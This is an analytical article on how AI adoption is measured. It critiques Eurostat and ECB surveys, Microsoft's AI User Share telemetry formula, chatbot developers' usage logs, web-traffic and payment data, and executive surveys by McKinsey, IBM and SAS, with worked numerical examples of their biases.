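Eurostat's rates are also going out of date quickly. The next update is due in April 2027, but some national offices publish earlier. In Latvia, 58.2% of internet users used AI in 2026, up from 35.1% a year earlier, according to *Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā* (2026), a release from the national statistical office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde. Since 94.3% of Latvians use the internet regularly, this is about 55% of all Latvians. The rate among internet users aged 55 to 64 tripled, from 12.1% to 36.8%. Unless a change in the question caused part of the jump, the EU's 33% is now far too low.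 If the EU rate had grown half as fast as Latvia's, it would now be about 44%.

### Other figures for Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries and finds much higher figures for workers. The share using AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports a later ECB analysis, in which 44% of employed respondents used AI at least weekly and about 18% daily. A European Commission poll from February and March 2026 found that around 40% of the general public used generative AI weekly, according to HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*.

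| Survey | Who | When | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Workers, six European countries | January–February 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 32% |
| ECB (Cyprus Mail) | Workers, 11 euro area countries | 2026 | AI on the job | 52% |
| ECB (Business Quarter) | Employed people, euro area | Published November 2026 | AI at least weekly | 44% |
| Eurostat | People aged 16–74, EU | 2025 | Generative AI in the last three months | 33% |
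| European Commission (HTN) | EU citizens | February–March 2026 | Generative AI at least weekly | 40% |

The difference between 52% and 32% is larger than the transatlantic gap in the seven-country survey, and comparing the ECB's 52% with the American 43% would suggest that the euro area had overtaken the United States. Country mix probably doesn't explain the difference, because no euro area country in the seven-country survey reached even Britain's 36%, and the three largest (Germany, France and Italy) had the lowest rates of all. Growth during 2026 could explain some of it, since the ECB's rate rose by 11 points in a year. The rest probably comes from the question, which is about AI in general, or from the kind of people who answer.

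The ECB's figures also cast doubt on Bick and colleagues' finding that AI use barely grew in the three largest euro area economies. Latvia's figures do too, since the share of its internet users who used AI for work rose from 15.5% to 24.8%. The safest comparison between the United States and Europe still comes from the survey in which people in both were asked the same question at the same time, but it is almost a year old, and Europe may have narrowed the gap since.

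### The search for a common question

Household surveys worldwide have no agreed question about AI. The ITU's experts met five times between March and July 2025 to work on one. They agreed to define AI as technologies that imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, a definition adapted from Austria's statistical office. They also chose to measure whether people are aware of AI, whether they use it, how often, in which areas of life, and for which specific activities.

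According to the ITU report, the group did not settle on a question for measuring AI use. It thought that just asking "Have you used AI?" often fails because people interpret the question differently. Questions about activities, such as translating a text or generating an image, are easier to answer but become outdated as new uses appear. Questions about areas of life, such as education or health care, stay relevant longer, but respondents may not connect a particular tool with them. The group wanted more cognitive testing, in which researchers examine how people understand a question, before recommending either kind.

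A shared survey question would help most outside Europe, where national surveys differ in wording and reference period. The UN Development Programme, for example, asks about AI use over the past 12 months, while Eurostat asks about the past three, so the UN figure for a developing country would look too high beside Eurostat's figure for Denmark. For the United States, Bick and colleagues suggest adding AI questions to the government's main labour force survey, as the government did for computers in the 1980s. This would provide an official counterpart to the European household survey.

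### Online panels in poorer countries

International opinion polls often avoid differences in wording by asking the same question everywhere, but many reach people through online panels. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, people in emerging economies reported using AI more than people in advanced economies did. Ipsos, which regularly polls people in about 30 countries about AI, cautions that its samples in Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, among others, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

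Highly educated and high-income people use AI more than others in their country. In the EU, 49% of highly educated people had used generative AI, compared with 26% of those with a medium level of education and 22% of those with little or none. An online panel that reached only highly educated people would put the EU average at 49%, above the true rate for Denmark. Euronews (2026) reports that people in the highest-income households are the main users in 22 EU countries.

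The bias is much stronger where fewer people are online, and it can reverse a ranking. The invented figures below show how a country like India or Nigeria could rank above a richer one.

| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Adults whom an online panel can reach | 30% | 80% |
| AI use among them | 60% | 45% |
| AI use among other adults | 5% | 5% |
| True adoption rate | 21.5% | 37% |
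| Rate in the online panel | 60% | 45% |

People reachable by online surveys may use AI more in a poorer country than in a richer one, because in the poorer country they are mostly young city dwellers with degrees, while in the richer country they include most pensioners. Weighting does not solve this problem, because villagers who answer online surveys probably differ a lot from neighbours without internet access.

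A reader can roughly correct an online panel's rate by multiplying it by the share of the population that is online, since hardly anyone offline uses a chatbot. If half of a country's adults use the internet, a panel rate of 60% means that at most about 30% of all adults use AI. The true figure is probably lower, because online panels tend to attract better-educated internet users.

Face-to-face interviews with a random sample avoid this bias, but they are slow and expensive. For its 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, the EU agency Eurofound interviewed more than 36,600 people in person, for about 45 minutes each, in 35 countries, including poorer ones such as Albania and Kosovo. Eurofound's *Prevalence of the use of generative AI tools in the EU*, which draws on this survey, did not come out until April 2026.

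## Usage logs and payment records from companies

Technology companies' own records show which sites their customers visit, how many messages they send and which subscriptions they pay for. These records avoid the survey errors that occur when people misread a question or forget what they did last month. But each company sees only its own customers, so describing a whole country requires estimating what everyone else does.

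Microsoft's AI User Share, the largest-scale measure of this kind, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. It covers 147 economies, including many poor countries that surveys rarely reach. Microsoft began publishing it quarterly in 2026.

### How Microsoft calculates AI User Share

Windows computers send Microsoft usage data, or telemetry, though owners can choose to send less. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the company's technical report on the method, Misra, Wang and colleagues start with users who have at least 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. They then calculate the raw share, a, of these users who visited at least one of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek.

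In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users decline to share their data. If a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, the researchers pull its raw share toward the global average:

adjusted share = r × a + (1 − r) × g

Here g is the global average of the raw share, and r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites, the global average is 15%, and the country's opt-in rate is half the average. The adjusted share is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% = 27.5%. If the opt-in rate were average or higher, the researchers would not adjust the 40%.

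The next step allows for people who have no computer. The researchers divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of PCs and tablets, which they take from the web-analytics firm StatCounter, to estimate the total number of devices. Dividing this by the number of people aged 15 to 64 gives a device ratio, R, which can exceed 1 because some people have several devices. They then rescale it:

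device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (R − R<sub>min</sub>) / (R<sub>90</sub> − R<sub>min</sub>)

R<sub>min</sub> is the lowest ratio of any country, and R<sub>90</sub> is the 90th percentile, which a tenth of countries exceed. If these are 0.03 and 1.2, a country with 0.94 devices per person gets a device factor of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.91/1.17 = 0.8, and its estimated share of people who use AI on a computer is D = 27.5% × 0.8 = 22%.

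The data come mostly from desktop computers, so the researchers add phones by assumption. They multiply D by m, the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in the country, also from StatCounter, to get M, the share of people who use AI on a phone. Some people do both, and the last step subtracts them:

AI User Share = D + M − D × M

If mobile and desktop traffic are equal, m is 1 and the figure for the hypothetical country is 22% + 22% − 4.8% = 39%. The table shows how much the pull toward the average changes the result.

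| Step | With the pull toward the average | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of Windows users who use AI | 40% | 40% |
| Adjusted share | 27.5% | 40% |
| Users on computers (× 0.8) | 22% | 32% |
| Users on phones (× 1) | 22% | 32% |
| Overlap | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| AI User Share | 39% | 54% |

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

Pulling a country's figure toward the average reduces the chance variation in small samples, but Windows has so many users that even a low opt-in rate can leave a large sample. With 100,000 users and a raw share of 40%, the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The more serious worry is that people who share their data differ from those who don't, and this adjustment corrects for that only if those who opt out resemble the average Windows user worldwide. For a rich European country, its neighbours would be a better guide.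 If their average were 35%, the hypothetical country's AI User Share would be 51% rather than 39%.

The pull raises low estimates and lowers high ones. A country with a raw share of 5% and the same opt-in rate, device factor and traffic would move from about 8% to 15%. Countries with little data therefore end up with similar estimates, and some of the published figures fit this pattern. Denmark, Germany and Poland had AI User Shares of 26.7%, 26.5% and 26.4% in the first half of 2025, and of 31.2%, 31.1% and 31.0% in the first quarter of 2026. Yet in the EU enterprise survey, firms in Denmark were five times as likely to use AI as firms in Poland. It is unlikely that people in these three countries use AI at nearly the same rate and that the rate also grows equally fast in each. Microsoft could show whether the pull explains the similarity by publishing each country's opt-in rate next to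 its result.

The 90-minute threshold can also make the estimate too high. Misra and colleagues use it to exclude people who rarely use their Windows computer and do most of their browsing elsewhere, which is reasonable, but later steps apply the active users' rate to every computer in the country. If 70 out of 100 Windows users pass the threshold and 40% of them use AI, while only 10% of the other 30 do, the true rate is 31%. Applying the 40% rate to everyone then gives too high an estimate, unless the occasional users visit AI sites on some other device.

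The device factor is a country's position on a scale that runs from the country with the fewest devices to one near the top, although Misra and colleagues label it in their main formula as the share of people who have a computer. If computers became more common elsewhere and R<sub>90</sub> rose from 1.2 to 1.3, the hypothetical country's factor would fall from 0.8 to 0.74 with no change at home. Because of the constant of 0.1, the country with the fewest devices gets a factor of 10%, even if only 3% of its people have a computer. The researchers added the constant because they thought the estimates for such countries would otherwise be unrealistically low. The ratio of devices to people is also too high in countries with many older computer owners, because the device count includes pensioners' computers while the population count stops at age 64.

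This step affects one of the technical report's main findings, that AI use rises closely with GDP per head (a rank correlation of 0.83). Part of that correlation comes from the formula, because computers are more common in rich countries. If two countries have equal mobile and desktop traffic, and 20% of Windows users in each visit AI sites, a device factor of 1 gives an AI User Share of 36%, while a factor of 0.3 gives 12%. Some of that difference is real, since people without a computer have fewer ways to use AI. In practice, poorer countries also have more mobile traffic, which narrows the gap.

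Misra and colleagues call their extension to phones difficult to validate. They assume that the balance between mobile and desktop is the same for AI as for the web in general, that people behave similarly on both, and that the relationship is stable over time. These assumptions may not hold. Somebody may read news on a phone but open ChatGPT only at a desk, and web traffic leaves out the chatbots' phone apps. Web traffic also counts page views, whereas AI User Share counts people. If the true mobile-to-desktop ratio for AI were 0.5 instead of 1, the hypothetical country's share would be 31%, and if it were 1.5, the share would be 48%.

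The rule for extreme values also creates an odd jump. When a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times its region's average, the researchers replace it with the regional average instead of capping it. Suppose the regional average is 1.5, which makes the limit 2.7, and 10% of people in each of two countries use AI on a computer. The country with a ratio of 2.6 keeps it and gets an AI User Share of 33%. The country with a ratio of 2.8 is assigned 1.5 and gets 24%, even though its people rely more on their phones.

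The last step assumes that AI use on computers and AI use on phones are independent. In the example, this means that only 22% of people who use AI on a computer also use it on a phone, the same rate as everybody else. Misra and colleagues concede that the real overlap is probably larger and that the final figure may be slightly too high. "Slightly" seems to understate the possible error, because if half of the computer users also used AI on their phones, the share would be 33%, six points lower.

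A country's trend is more reliable than its level, because errors in the device and mobile factors mostly carry over from one quarter to the next. But when a country's opt-in rate is very low, much of its estimated growth comes from the global average. With r at 0.2, four-fifths of any change in the worldwide raw share is passed on to the national share.

### Thin data and borrowed averages

Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in some countries, "like Russia, Iran, and partly China", so estimates there may be incomplete. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the figures, repeats the warning. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) nonetheless lists Iran (up 31%) and Russia (up 25%) among the fifteen economies where AI use had grown fastest since mid-2025. Both started from under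 10% and have limited telemetry, so these growth rates are weak evidence of how fast AI use grew there.

The figure for China depends on the averaging period. According to the text of the technical report, DeepSeek's launch in January 2025 more than doubled China's AI User Share, from 8% to 20%, making China the largest AI market with over 195 million users. The report's country table gives 15.4%. The 20% is a three-month average, while the table seems to average data going back to late 2024. Microsoft's figure for the second half of 2025 was 16.3%, so either a good part of DeepSeek's new users left or the figures are not comparable.

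For small countries and countries with little traffic, the researchers calculate one rate for a group of neighbours. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger therefore all have 8.71%, and Ethiopia, Uganda and Burundi all have 6.37%. Because these are not separate measurements for each country, they cannot show whether Nigeria itself ranks above or below Kenya.

The borrowed averages produce stranger results when the researchers divide them by internet access to get the rate among people who are online. The appendix gives 55% for Burundi, higher than Norway's 46%, because hardly anyone in Burundi is online and the 6.37% is an average for the whole East African group. Misra and colleagues leave such countries out when they argue that poorer countries have a large unmet demand for AI. They rely on 15 countries with their own estimates, where an average of 23% of internet users use AI, compared with 20%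 elsewhere. But the estimates rest on Windows users, who in Zambia or Pakistan are probably richer and better educated than people who go online only by phone. Online panels in poorer countries have the same problem.

To validate the metric, Misra and colleagues compare it with Google searches for "ChatGPT", which are relatively common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. This comparison gives weak support because Sri Lanka's AI User Share is only 6% of the population and 12% of internet users, among the lower results in the table, and Peru's 16% of internet users is also below average. The report's link to the search data covers a single day.

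### The latest results

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, up from 17.8% in the first quarter, according to a Microsoft report covered by the Emirati newspaper البيان in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, 73.3%, which the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) also reports, and the United States had 33.0%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the Emirates 70.1% in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), but that is the first-quarter figure.

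| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 38.9% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
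| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |

The Emirates' 73.3% is the output of a formula, not the share of Emirati computer users whom Microsoft saw visit AI sites. With a device factor of 1 and equal mobile and desktop traffic, the formula would give that result if 48% of computer users visited AI sites. Under the same assumptions, the American 33.0% would require 18%.

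The United States ranks only 21st, just above Germany and far below France, although it was well ahead of both in the seven-country worker survey. Some of the discrepancy may come from computers that the telemetry misses. Macs and Chromebooks are common in the United States, and Microsoft assumes that their owners use AI as much as Windows users do. If a third of American computers did not run Windows and their owners were 1.5 times as likely to use AI, the true rate on computers would be about a sixth higher than the Windows rate. Company computers may also be under-represented because administrators often restrict diagnostic data. That would hide more AI use in the United States than elsewhere, since the American lead is largest at work. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the 17-point gap with France.

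Microsoft also emphasizes a widening gap between the "Global North" (richer countries) and the "Global South", but whether poorer countries are falling behind depends on whether one compares percentage points or relative growth. In the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 2.8 percentage points in the North and 1.3 in the South, which Microsoft describes as the North growing more than twice as fast. In relative terms, the shares grew by 11% and 9%. By the second quarter, البيان reports, they had reached 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap had widened again, to 12.6 points, but both shares had grown by 5%, with the South's growing slightly faster.

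### Criticism from outside Microsoft

AIport, a newsletter on AI, has published the most detailed criticism of Microsoft's estimates. Its main argument is that they reflect how much AI use Microsoft can see, which is less wherever people use local products. The 19 services in the count do not include Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance with more than 100 million daily users in China, or Yuanbao, which people use inside the messaging app WeChat. The count also misses AI inside Yandex's browser in Russia and Baidu's search engine. AIport compares Microsoft's figure of 16.3% for China with an official Chinese figure of 36.5% of the population. It also reports that Anton Gorelkin, a Russian member of parliament, dismissed the Russian estimate because Microsoft has withdrawn from the country.

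The criticism is right about Doubao, which is too large to leave out of a useful estimate of the Chinese total. The charge of Western bias is less convincing, because the list includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, as well as Russia's Alice and GigaChat and Korea's CLOVA X. Someone who uses both Doubao and DeepSeek still counts as a user. Microsoft does not count AI built into search engines in any country, including Google's AI summaries. This omission matters more in countries where people mostly use AI inside large all-purpose apps.

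AIport also objects that people in Iran, China and Russia often reach foreign AI services through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. That would lower the measured rates in those three countries. It could also inflate the rate of a small country that hosts many VPN servers, because a few thousand extra users would raise its rate more than they would raise Germany's. How much this matters depends on whether Microsoft determines a user's country from the IP address or from the computer's settings, which the technical report does not explain.

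Two of the AIport newsletter's objections are mistaken. The 90-minute threshold applies to use of the Microsoft product as a whole, and a user who meets it may need only one visit to an AI site to be counted. The newsletter takes the threshold to mean 90 minutes a month on AI sites, which would exclude most casual users. Blending with the global average does undercount adoption, as AIport writes, but only in countries above that average.

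Microsoft acknowledges that no single metric is perfect but calls AI User Share the strongest cross-country measure available. The company sells AI and so has an interest in that judgement, but the claim holds up for breadth and speed. No survey covers as many countries every quarter with one method, and none could have detected the surge of DeepSeek users in China within weeks. A random-sample survey such as Eurostat's is better evidence for the level of adoption in any one rich country.

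### What AI developers see in their own data

Anthropic and OpenAI know far more than Microsoft about how people use their own chatbots, and almost nothing about anyone else's. Anthropic's Economic Index report of 2025 compares countries with an index of use per head:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age people

The index divides a country's share of all conversations by its share of the working-age population in the countries covered, so a country with 6% of conversations and 2% of working-age people scores 3. Singapore had about 4.6, the United States 3.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. A country's score can fall while its use grows, if use elsewhere grows faster.

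The index also measures volume of use, so one programmer who starts fifty conversations a week counts as much as fifty people who start one each. This helps explain why the index shows much wider gaps between countries than AI User Share does. Singapore's score is 17 times India's, while its AI User Share in the first half of 2025 was only four times as high (58.6% against 14.2%). Claude's customers are also unusual. In India, more than half of their use was for programming, compared with roughly a third worldwide, which reflects India's software industry more than its population.

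OpenAI's researchers reported in September 2025 that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. Growth was fastest in low-income countries. Weekly users are a closer measure of adoption than Anthropic's counts of conversations, but each user is an account, and one person can have more than one. The study also covered only consumer plans, so it left out employees who use ChatGPT through a company subscription.

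These numbers offer a rough check on Microsoft's global estimate. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so the 16.3% for the second half of 2025 means about 860 million users. China accounts for about 160 million of them at Microsoft's rate, which leaves 700 million in the rest of the world. ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, already had that many weekly users in July. Microsoft's total would have to be higher to include people who used only Gemini, Copilot or Meta's assistant, or who opened ChatGPT less than once a week. Duplicate accounts and users outside the age range reduce the discrepancy, but the global AI User Share is more likely to be too low than too high.

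Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in China, so their data cannot help compare China with the United States. The data also miss people who use a model through another company's software, and they depend on each developer's market share. If Europeans preferred ChatGPT and Americans divided their time between ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's index would show an American lead even if both groups used AI equally. The logs measure depth of use better than surveys do, because they record how many messages people sent and what the messages were about, which survey respondents remember poorly.

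### Web-traffic studies

Web-traffic data cover many suppliers at once, including those that publish no usage figures. The World Bank's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (August 2024), by Yan Liu and He Wang, used estimates from Semrush, a marketing company that infers website visits largely from the browsing records of a panel of internet users. It found that the 40 most popular generative AI tools received almost 3 billion visits in March 2024, over 80% of them to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for more than half of the traffic and low-income countries for less than 1%.

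When Liu and Wang rank countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user, some very small countries rank highest. Misra and colleagues point to Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis, and suspect that a handful of heavy users explains their high rates. This is plausible, because in a country with 40,000 internet users, 100 students who each open ChatGPT 300 times a month add 0.75 visits per internet user, compared with less than 0.001 in a country with 40 million. The browsing panel probably also has very few members in small countries, each representing many people.

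Misra and colleagues also object that a rate per internet user ignores the third of humanity without reliable internet access. This is easy to fix by dividing the same visits by the whole population. Two other problems are harder to fix. Site visits don't measure the number of users, and they leave out phone apps, which matter more each year as chatbot users move to them. A ranking from 2024 is also too old to show which countries lead now.

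Traffic data are still better than surveys for comparing suppliers, because visitors do not have to remember which chatbot they opened. They can show within a month that a new product has taken users from an old one, and they cover countries where no one has surveyed AI use. If Microsoft added traffic data to its telemetry, as Misra and colleagues suggest, it could replace its assumption about phones with an estimate closer to a measurement, provided the data included apps.

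### Ramp's index of card payments

Ramp, a spending-software company, measures AI adoption from the payments of its tens of thousands of American customers. Its index counts a business as an adopter if it has a paid subscription to an AI model, platform or tool. Adoption on this index was 46.6% in December 2025, compared with about 18% in the BTOS.

Ramp's payment index shows higher AI adoption than the Census Bureau's survey. It should show lower adoption, because firms can use AI without paying for it and few pay for AI without using it. Either Ramp's customers are unusually likely to use AI or many firms that pay for it tell the Census Bureau that they don't use it.

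Ramp's data probably overstate AI adoption, and the BTOS probably misses some of it. Businesses that choose Ramp, a young financial software company, are likely to be newer and more technical than most. In the BTOS, the rate for professional services is about 33%, almost twice the national rate but still well short of Ramp's figure. The person who fills in the government questionnaire may not know that the marketing department bought an AI subscription, and the firm may not have used it in the two weeks the survey covers.

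Ramp's index misses every American firm that is not a customer, and among its customers it misses those whose staff use free chatbots or pay for their own. It can also miss AI that comes bundled with office software or appears on a cloud-computing bill. If more software companies include AI in their ordinary price, some firms will cancel separate subscriptions, and the index could fall while use rises. Changes in Ramp's customer base also affect the index. Signing up a few thousand technology start-ups would raise the rate even if no existing customer started buying AI.

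Payment data show that a firm thinks AI is worth paying for, which surveys of intentions or impressions cannot. Ramp can also see how much each business spends, whether it renews and when it switches suppliers, all of which an executive would have to look up to answer a survey. If Ramp followed a fixed group of customers over time, the results would be good evidence of whether American firms are using AI more intensively. But its customers are American businesses, so the index cannot show whether European or Chinese firms are doing the same.

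## Executive surveys by consultancies and vendors

The most quoted figure on AI adoption probably comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which has surveyed managers about AI since 2017. In July 2024, 78% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function (McKinsey, *The state of AI*). The figure rose to 88% in mid-2025 (McKinsey, *AI at work but not at scale*) and 89% in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The EU enterprise survey found 20% in 2025.

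### Who answers McKinsey's survey

McKinsey maintains a panel of more than 33,000 people for its global surveys. Executives and professionals apply to join, then receive up to two invitations a month to online questionnaires in English. In return, they get an early look at the results, invitation-only webcasts and access to a private LinkedIn group. These rewards appeal mainly to people who already follow McKinsey's research, and a manager with no interest in AI has little reason to spend 20 minutes answering questions about it.

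McKinsey's 2026 survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, about 5% of the panel. McKinsey does not state how many people it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate. Most respondents were senior. Of the 1,490 who described how AI affected their own work, 654 were chief executives or other top officers and 424 were executives or senior managers, together 72%.

The sample also contains far too many large companies to represent firms in general. In 2026, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, a level that well under 1% of American firms reach.

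McKinsey weights answers only by each country's share of world GDP. China produces roughly a sixth of world GDP, so if 60 of the 1,719 respondents worked there, each would count about five times as much as the average respondent. This weighting corrects the mix of countries but not the excess of large firms and of people interested in AI. Panel members also do not have to name their employer, so several may be describing the same company. The 78% is therefore a share of respondents, not companies, and a multinational with thousands of managers is much more likely to be represented in it than a family firm.

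### Why the rate has stopped rising

Respondents to McKinsey's survey choose from eleven business functions, such as marketing, IT and human resources, and an organisation counts as an adopter if it uses AI in any of them. According to Our World in Data's *Share of companies using artificial intelligence technology* (2025), McKinsey did not strictly define "adopted" in the rounds up to 2024, so reported adoption ranged from a few employees trying out a tool to use across the whole company.

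With a question like this, the adoption rate soon approaches 100%. If each function uses AI with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a firm with k functions uses it somewhere is:

adoption rate = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>

If each business function independently has a probability q = 15% of using AI, 83% of firms with eleven functions count as adopters, compared with 39% of firms with three. Doubling q to 30% raises the rate for the eleven-function firms only to 98%. Functions within a firm are not independent, which lowers these rates, but adoption still rises more slowly as q increases.

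The one-point rise between 2025 and 2026 therefore understates how much AI use changed. Among organisations that used AI, the share only experimenting fell from 32% to 22%, while the share scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Combined with the headline rates, these figures imply that the share of all respondents whose organisations had moved past experimenting rose from 60% to 69%.

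McKinsey has also changed its definition of AI use several times.

| Rounds | Rate | What counted as using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20% | Use in a core part of the business or at scale |
| 2018, 2019 | 47%, 58% | At least one AI capability built into processes or products |
| 2020 to 2023 | 50%, 56%, 50%, 55% | Adopted in at least one function |
| Early 2024, July 2024 | 72%, 78% | Adopted in at least one function |
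| 2025, 2026 | 88%, 89% | Regular use in at least one function |

McKinsey's reported adoption rate fell from 56% in 2021 to 50% in 2022, although its definition of adoption did not change. So many companies are unlikely to have given up AI in one year, and chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than four points in samples of this size. The rest of the fall probably came from changes in who answered, or from GDP weights that gave a few respondents a lot of influence. Small movements in the McKinsey series are therefore weak evidence that adoption rose or fell.

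### Five regions, few respondents

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics, breaks the McKinsey rates down by region.

| Region | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 57% | 80% | 91% |
| North America | 61% | 82% | 90% |
| Greater China | 48% | 75% | 88% |
| Developing markets | 49% | 77% | 88% |
| Asia-Pacific | 58% | 72% | 82% |

The survey cannot rank the first four regions in the table, because they are within three points of each other. If the 1,993 respondents of 2025 were spread evenly, each region would have about 400, and a difference of less than four or five points between two regions could be chance. The weights widen that margin. China seems to have almost caught up with the United States, and Europe seems slightly ahead of both, but these gaps could be chance.

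The survey is even less useful for estimating the rate in a single country, since the 2026 round averaged 18 respondents per country. "Greater China" includes Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau, and a manager there who answers English questionnaires for an American consultancy is more likely than most to work for an international company. "Developing markets" combines India, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa. Because responses are weighted by GDP, the result for this group depends mostly on India and Brazil and provides almost no evidence about Morocco or Peru.

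### Vendors that rank countries

Technology vendors commission larger surveys and do publish national rates. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 8,584 IT professionals for IBM in November 2023. IBM's *Data Suggests Growth in Enterprise Adoption of AI* (2024) reports that, at companies with more than 1,000 employees, 59% of respondents in India, 58% in the United Arab Emirates, 53% in Singapore and 50% in China said their company was actively using AI, compared with only 28% in Spain and 26% in France. Respondents had to work full-time as managers or above and know something about how their company used IT.

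IBM calls the sample representative and gives a margin of error of one point. That is the margin for a random sample of 8,584, and it applies only to the worldwide total. The margins for single countries are wider, but chance still cannot explain the 33-point gap between India and France. The choice of respondents might explain much of it because, as with online panels of the public, respondents in India are probably much less typical of their country than those in France.

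*AI adoption rising, says IBM survey* (Lin) reports that China had the highest AI adoption rate in IBM's 2022 survey, at 58%, compared with 57% for India and 25% for the United States. By late 2023 the Chinese figure was 50%. Chinese companies are unlikely to have cut back on AI in the year after ChatGPT appeared, so the sample or the sizes of firm it covered must have changed. A later IBM survey, Morning Consult's *ROI of AI* (2024), was limited to directors or above with authority over matters such as purchasing, at companies with at least 101 employees. Each new set of screening questions selects a different group of firms, so the IBM surveys do not form a consistent time series.

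The software company SAS hired Coleman Parkes, a research firm, to survey 1,600 decision makers between February and April 2024. SAS's *China leads world in GenAI usage while US leads in full implementation* reports that 83% of respondents' organisations in China used generative AI, compared with 70% in Britain and 65% in the United States. Respondents were responsible for generative AI strategy or data analytics at organisations with at least 500 employees. The survey therefore excluded companies with nobody in such a job, which are the least likely to use AI.

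The survey covered 17 countries and regions, or about 94 respondents each if they were spread evenly. With samples of that size, China's 18-point lead over the United States is larger than chance would normally produce, but the American lead in "full implementation", 24% against 19%, is not. A five-point difference would be statistically significant only with about 520 respondents in each country, who together would make up almost two-thirds of the whole sample. Yet SAS put both results in its headline, and a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post ran under a headline saying that China led the world in generative AI adoption.

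### How 78% and 20% can both be right

The two figures are a year apart. In 2024, when McKinsey found 78%, the EU rate was 13.5%. The fairer comparison is between McKinsey's 88% and the EU's 20%, both for 2025. The example below starts from an invented economy that resembles the EU and changes one thing at a time.

Suppose that of 1,000 firms with 10 or more workers, 830 are small, 140 are medium-sized and 30 are large. If 17% of the small firms and 30% of the medium-sized ones use AI, as in the official statistics, and 56% of the large ones do, then about 200 firms, or 20%, use AI.

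Now suppose a survey samples executives instead, and 50% of them work for large firms, 30% for medium-sized firms and 20% for small ones. The rate becomes 0.5 × 56% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 17%, or about 40%, although no firm has changed its behaviour.

Executives may also count experiments that a firm would not report to a statistical office. In McKinsey's 2025 round, 32% of adopters, or 28% of all respondents, were only experimenting. Adding these 28 points raises the total from 40% to 68%.

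Finally, suppose that executives at firms that use AI are twice as likely to answer as the rest. The rate is then (2 × 68) / (2 × 68 + 32), or 81%.

| Change | Rate |
|---|---|
| All firms with 10 or more workers, counted equally | 20% |
| Half the answers come from large firms | 40% |
| Experiments count as use | 68% |
| Executives at AI-using firms answer twice as often | 81% |

The last two steps are rough. Some experimenting firms would also count as AI users in the EU survey, so the third step may be smaller, and nobody knows how much more readily AI users respond. But ordinary differences in method are enough to produce a fourfold gap without any dishonesty. The EU survey estimates the share of firms that use AI, while McKinsey's gives the share of responding executives who know of AI use somewhere in their organisation.

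Better-designed executive surveys also find high rates of AI use. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere, and found that 70% of their firms used AI (Werner 2026, *New International Survey Finds 70% of Firms Using AI*). This suggests that McKinsey's use of a volunteer panel explains only a small part of the gap, and that the questions and the mix of firms explain more.

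### From respondents to companies

A few small changes of wording turned McKinsey's 78% into a statistic about the world's companies. In McKinsey's report, 78% of respondents say their organisations use AI. Stanford HAI republishes the McKinsey results in its yearly AI Index, and the highlights of the 2026 edition give the latest rate as 88% "of surveyed organizations". The main text adds the caveat that the data are self-reported and "directional rather than comprehensive".

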